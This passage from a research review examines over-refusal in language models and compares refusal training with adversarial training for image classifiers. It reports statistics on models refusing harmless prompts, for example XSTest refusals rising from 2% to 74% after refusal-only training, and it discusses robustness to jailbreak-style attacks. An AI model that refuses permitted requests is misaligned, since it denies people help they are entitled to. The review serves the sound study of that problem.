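The hundredfold difference exaggerates the contrast. The two models' average scores were 0.737 and 0.670, and the figures suggest that the cut-off for "severe" was about 0.75. Many of Mistral's refusals fall just above that cut-off, while nearly all of Qwen's fall below it. The score also rises as the two prompts' tokens differ more, so a model can get a low score even when it answers one prompt and refuses an almost identical one, which is the clearest kind of inconsistency. A simpler measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which the model answers some versions and refuses others.

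### Training on prompts near the boundary

Two studies use harmless prompts near the refusal boundary as training data, much as some image methods train on examples near the decision boundary. To select these prompts, Pan and colleagues compute the direction in activation space from harmful prompts to harmless ones that the model wrongly refuses. They then rank harmless candidates by how closely the direction from a harmful prompt to each candidate matches it.

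The selected prompts make a much harder test for some models. In English, Llama-2-7B refused 6.0% of the ordinary pool of harmless prompts and 61.3% of the selected ones, while the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model refused 1.6% and 2.1%. In Italian, Llama-2-7B refused only about 1% of the selected prompts. The ranking uses direction but not distance, so a highly ranked prompt is not necessarily close to the boundary.

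Training on the selected prompts helped only slightly. Pan and colleagues trained each model on pairs of responses, with GPT-4o's response as the preferred answer and the model's own as the rejected one. The table shows how often the models refused harmless prompts from the new test after this training.

| Model | No extra training | Random harmless prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
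| Qwen2.5 | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |

Selected prompts reduced over-refusal at least twice as much as random ones, but by at most 1.5 points. The reduction was probably small partly because the models already answered most such prompts, so many training pairs compared two helpful answers and taught the models little about refusing. Pan and colleagues say their method preserves safety, but this experiment did not test that claim because it measured only refusals of harmless prompts.

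Pairs of prompts with the same topic but different intent had a far larger effect. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but still answer other political questions. They first trained it only to refuse harmful political prompts. Its refusal rate on such prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and its rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But its refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, also rose from 2% to 74%.

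They then built pairs from the harmful training prompts. A pair might consist of a request to manipulate first-time voters and a request to explain to them how voting works. In a separate comparison, they added only the harmless members, about 5,000 prompts, and trained the model to keep responding to them as it had originally. The test used 1,539 new pairs:

| Training data | Harmless members refused | Harmful members refused |
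|---|---|---|
| Without the harmless members of pairs | 32.94% | 91.88% |
| With the harmless members of pairs | 4.16% | 87.72% |

Over-refusal fell by 28.8 percentage points, and refusal of harmful prompts fell by 4.2. A general increase in leniency could lower both rates, but probably not in these proportions. Suppose the tendency to provoke refusal is normally distributed within each group of prompts, with the same spread in both. Making the first model lenient enough to refuse only 4.16% of harmless prompts would then reduce its refusals of harmful ones to about 54%. The second model still refused 87.72% of harmful prompts, which suggests that it learned to tell harmful intent from harmless.

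Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage an answer can do. López-Ávila and colleagues tested this on one topic and mainly one model, and had not fully checked for near-duplicates between the training and test prompts. The refusal rates in their table and in Pan and colleagues' table were measured on ordinary prompts rather than attacks designed to get past the retrained models, so they are closer to clean accuracy than to robust accuracy.

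### Does the trade-off reappear?

In image models, training for more robustness usually costs some clean accuracy. If language models face a similar trade-off, those that refuse more harmless requests should comply with fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). Five of the models show why:

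| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The first three models fit a trade-off, but Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both, as one would expect if some models are better at recognising harm.

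The audit shows that frequent refusals are a poor guide to safety, but not that a developer can make a given model stricter without a trade-off. The 21 models differ in their data, size and training, and those differences can hide a trade-off within each model. The same thing happens with images. The leading network on RobustBench beats the original network of Mądry and colleagues on both clean and robust accuracy, yet raising the robustness weight in TRADES still lowers clean accuracy. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation, about −0.46 to 0.41, is consistent with a moderate trade-off even between models.

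Experiments that change a single model are better evidence, and they do show the trade-off. Refusal-only training made Qwen3-8B much safer but much less likely to answer harmless prompts, and CAT lowered the win rate of all six models that Fu and Wang tested. As with images, the size of the trade-off depends on the training data. Adding the harmless prompts from the pairs to the training recovered most of the lost answers, with a small loss of safety.

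### Where the comparison with images fails

Adversarial training for images assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the norm ball. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain that the goal for language models is instead to avoid harmful output, whatever the prompt. If a perturbation makes a harmful response likely, the model should learn not to give that response, even if the perturbed prompt no longer means what the original did. Hu and colleagues can therefore set the radius to infinity and limit the attack only by its number of steps. With images, an infinite radius would require the same label for every possible picture.

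Even large balls don't cover natural language well. Hu and colleagues argue that models trained this way remain vulnerable to ordinary rewordings because the original training prompts are too few and too similar. They use a second language model to generate more varied prompts, then apply embedding perturbations to those. They report considerably more robustness than with earlier methods. Their method mainly aims to improve the data's coverage, whereas the image methods in earlier sections mostly change how training uses existing images.

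These training methods also treat the two sides of the refusal boundary differently. They perturb only harmful requests and use harmless ones just to preserve ordinary behaviour, whereas an attack on an image classifier can start from any class. The adversarial part of the loss therefore does not protect a harmless request from being refused after a small change in wording.

The true boundary is also less definite for language models than for photographs, where people usually agree on whether the picture shows a cat. López-Ávila and colleagues call the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information a choice for whoever deploys the model, so the same refusal can be right in one product and wrong in another. Measurements also depend on judgement. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade the responses and got similar rates of over-refusal from both, but substantially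 different rates of harmful compliance.

Finally, besides answering or refusing, a language model can reason about a request first, or answer only the harmless part. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that models should learn to consider unsafe readings of an ambiguous request without letting those readings decide the response. In its tests, a model trained to examine unsafe readings was also more robust to attacks that target its reasoning.
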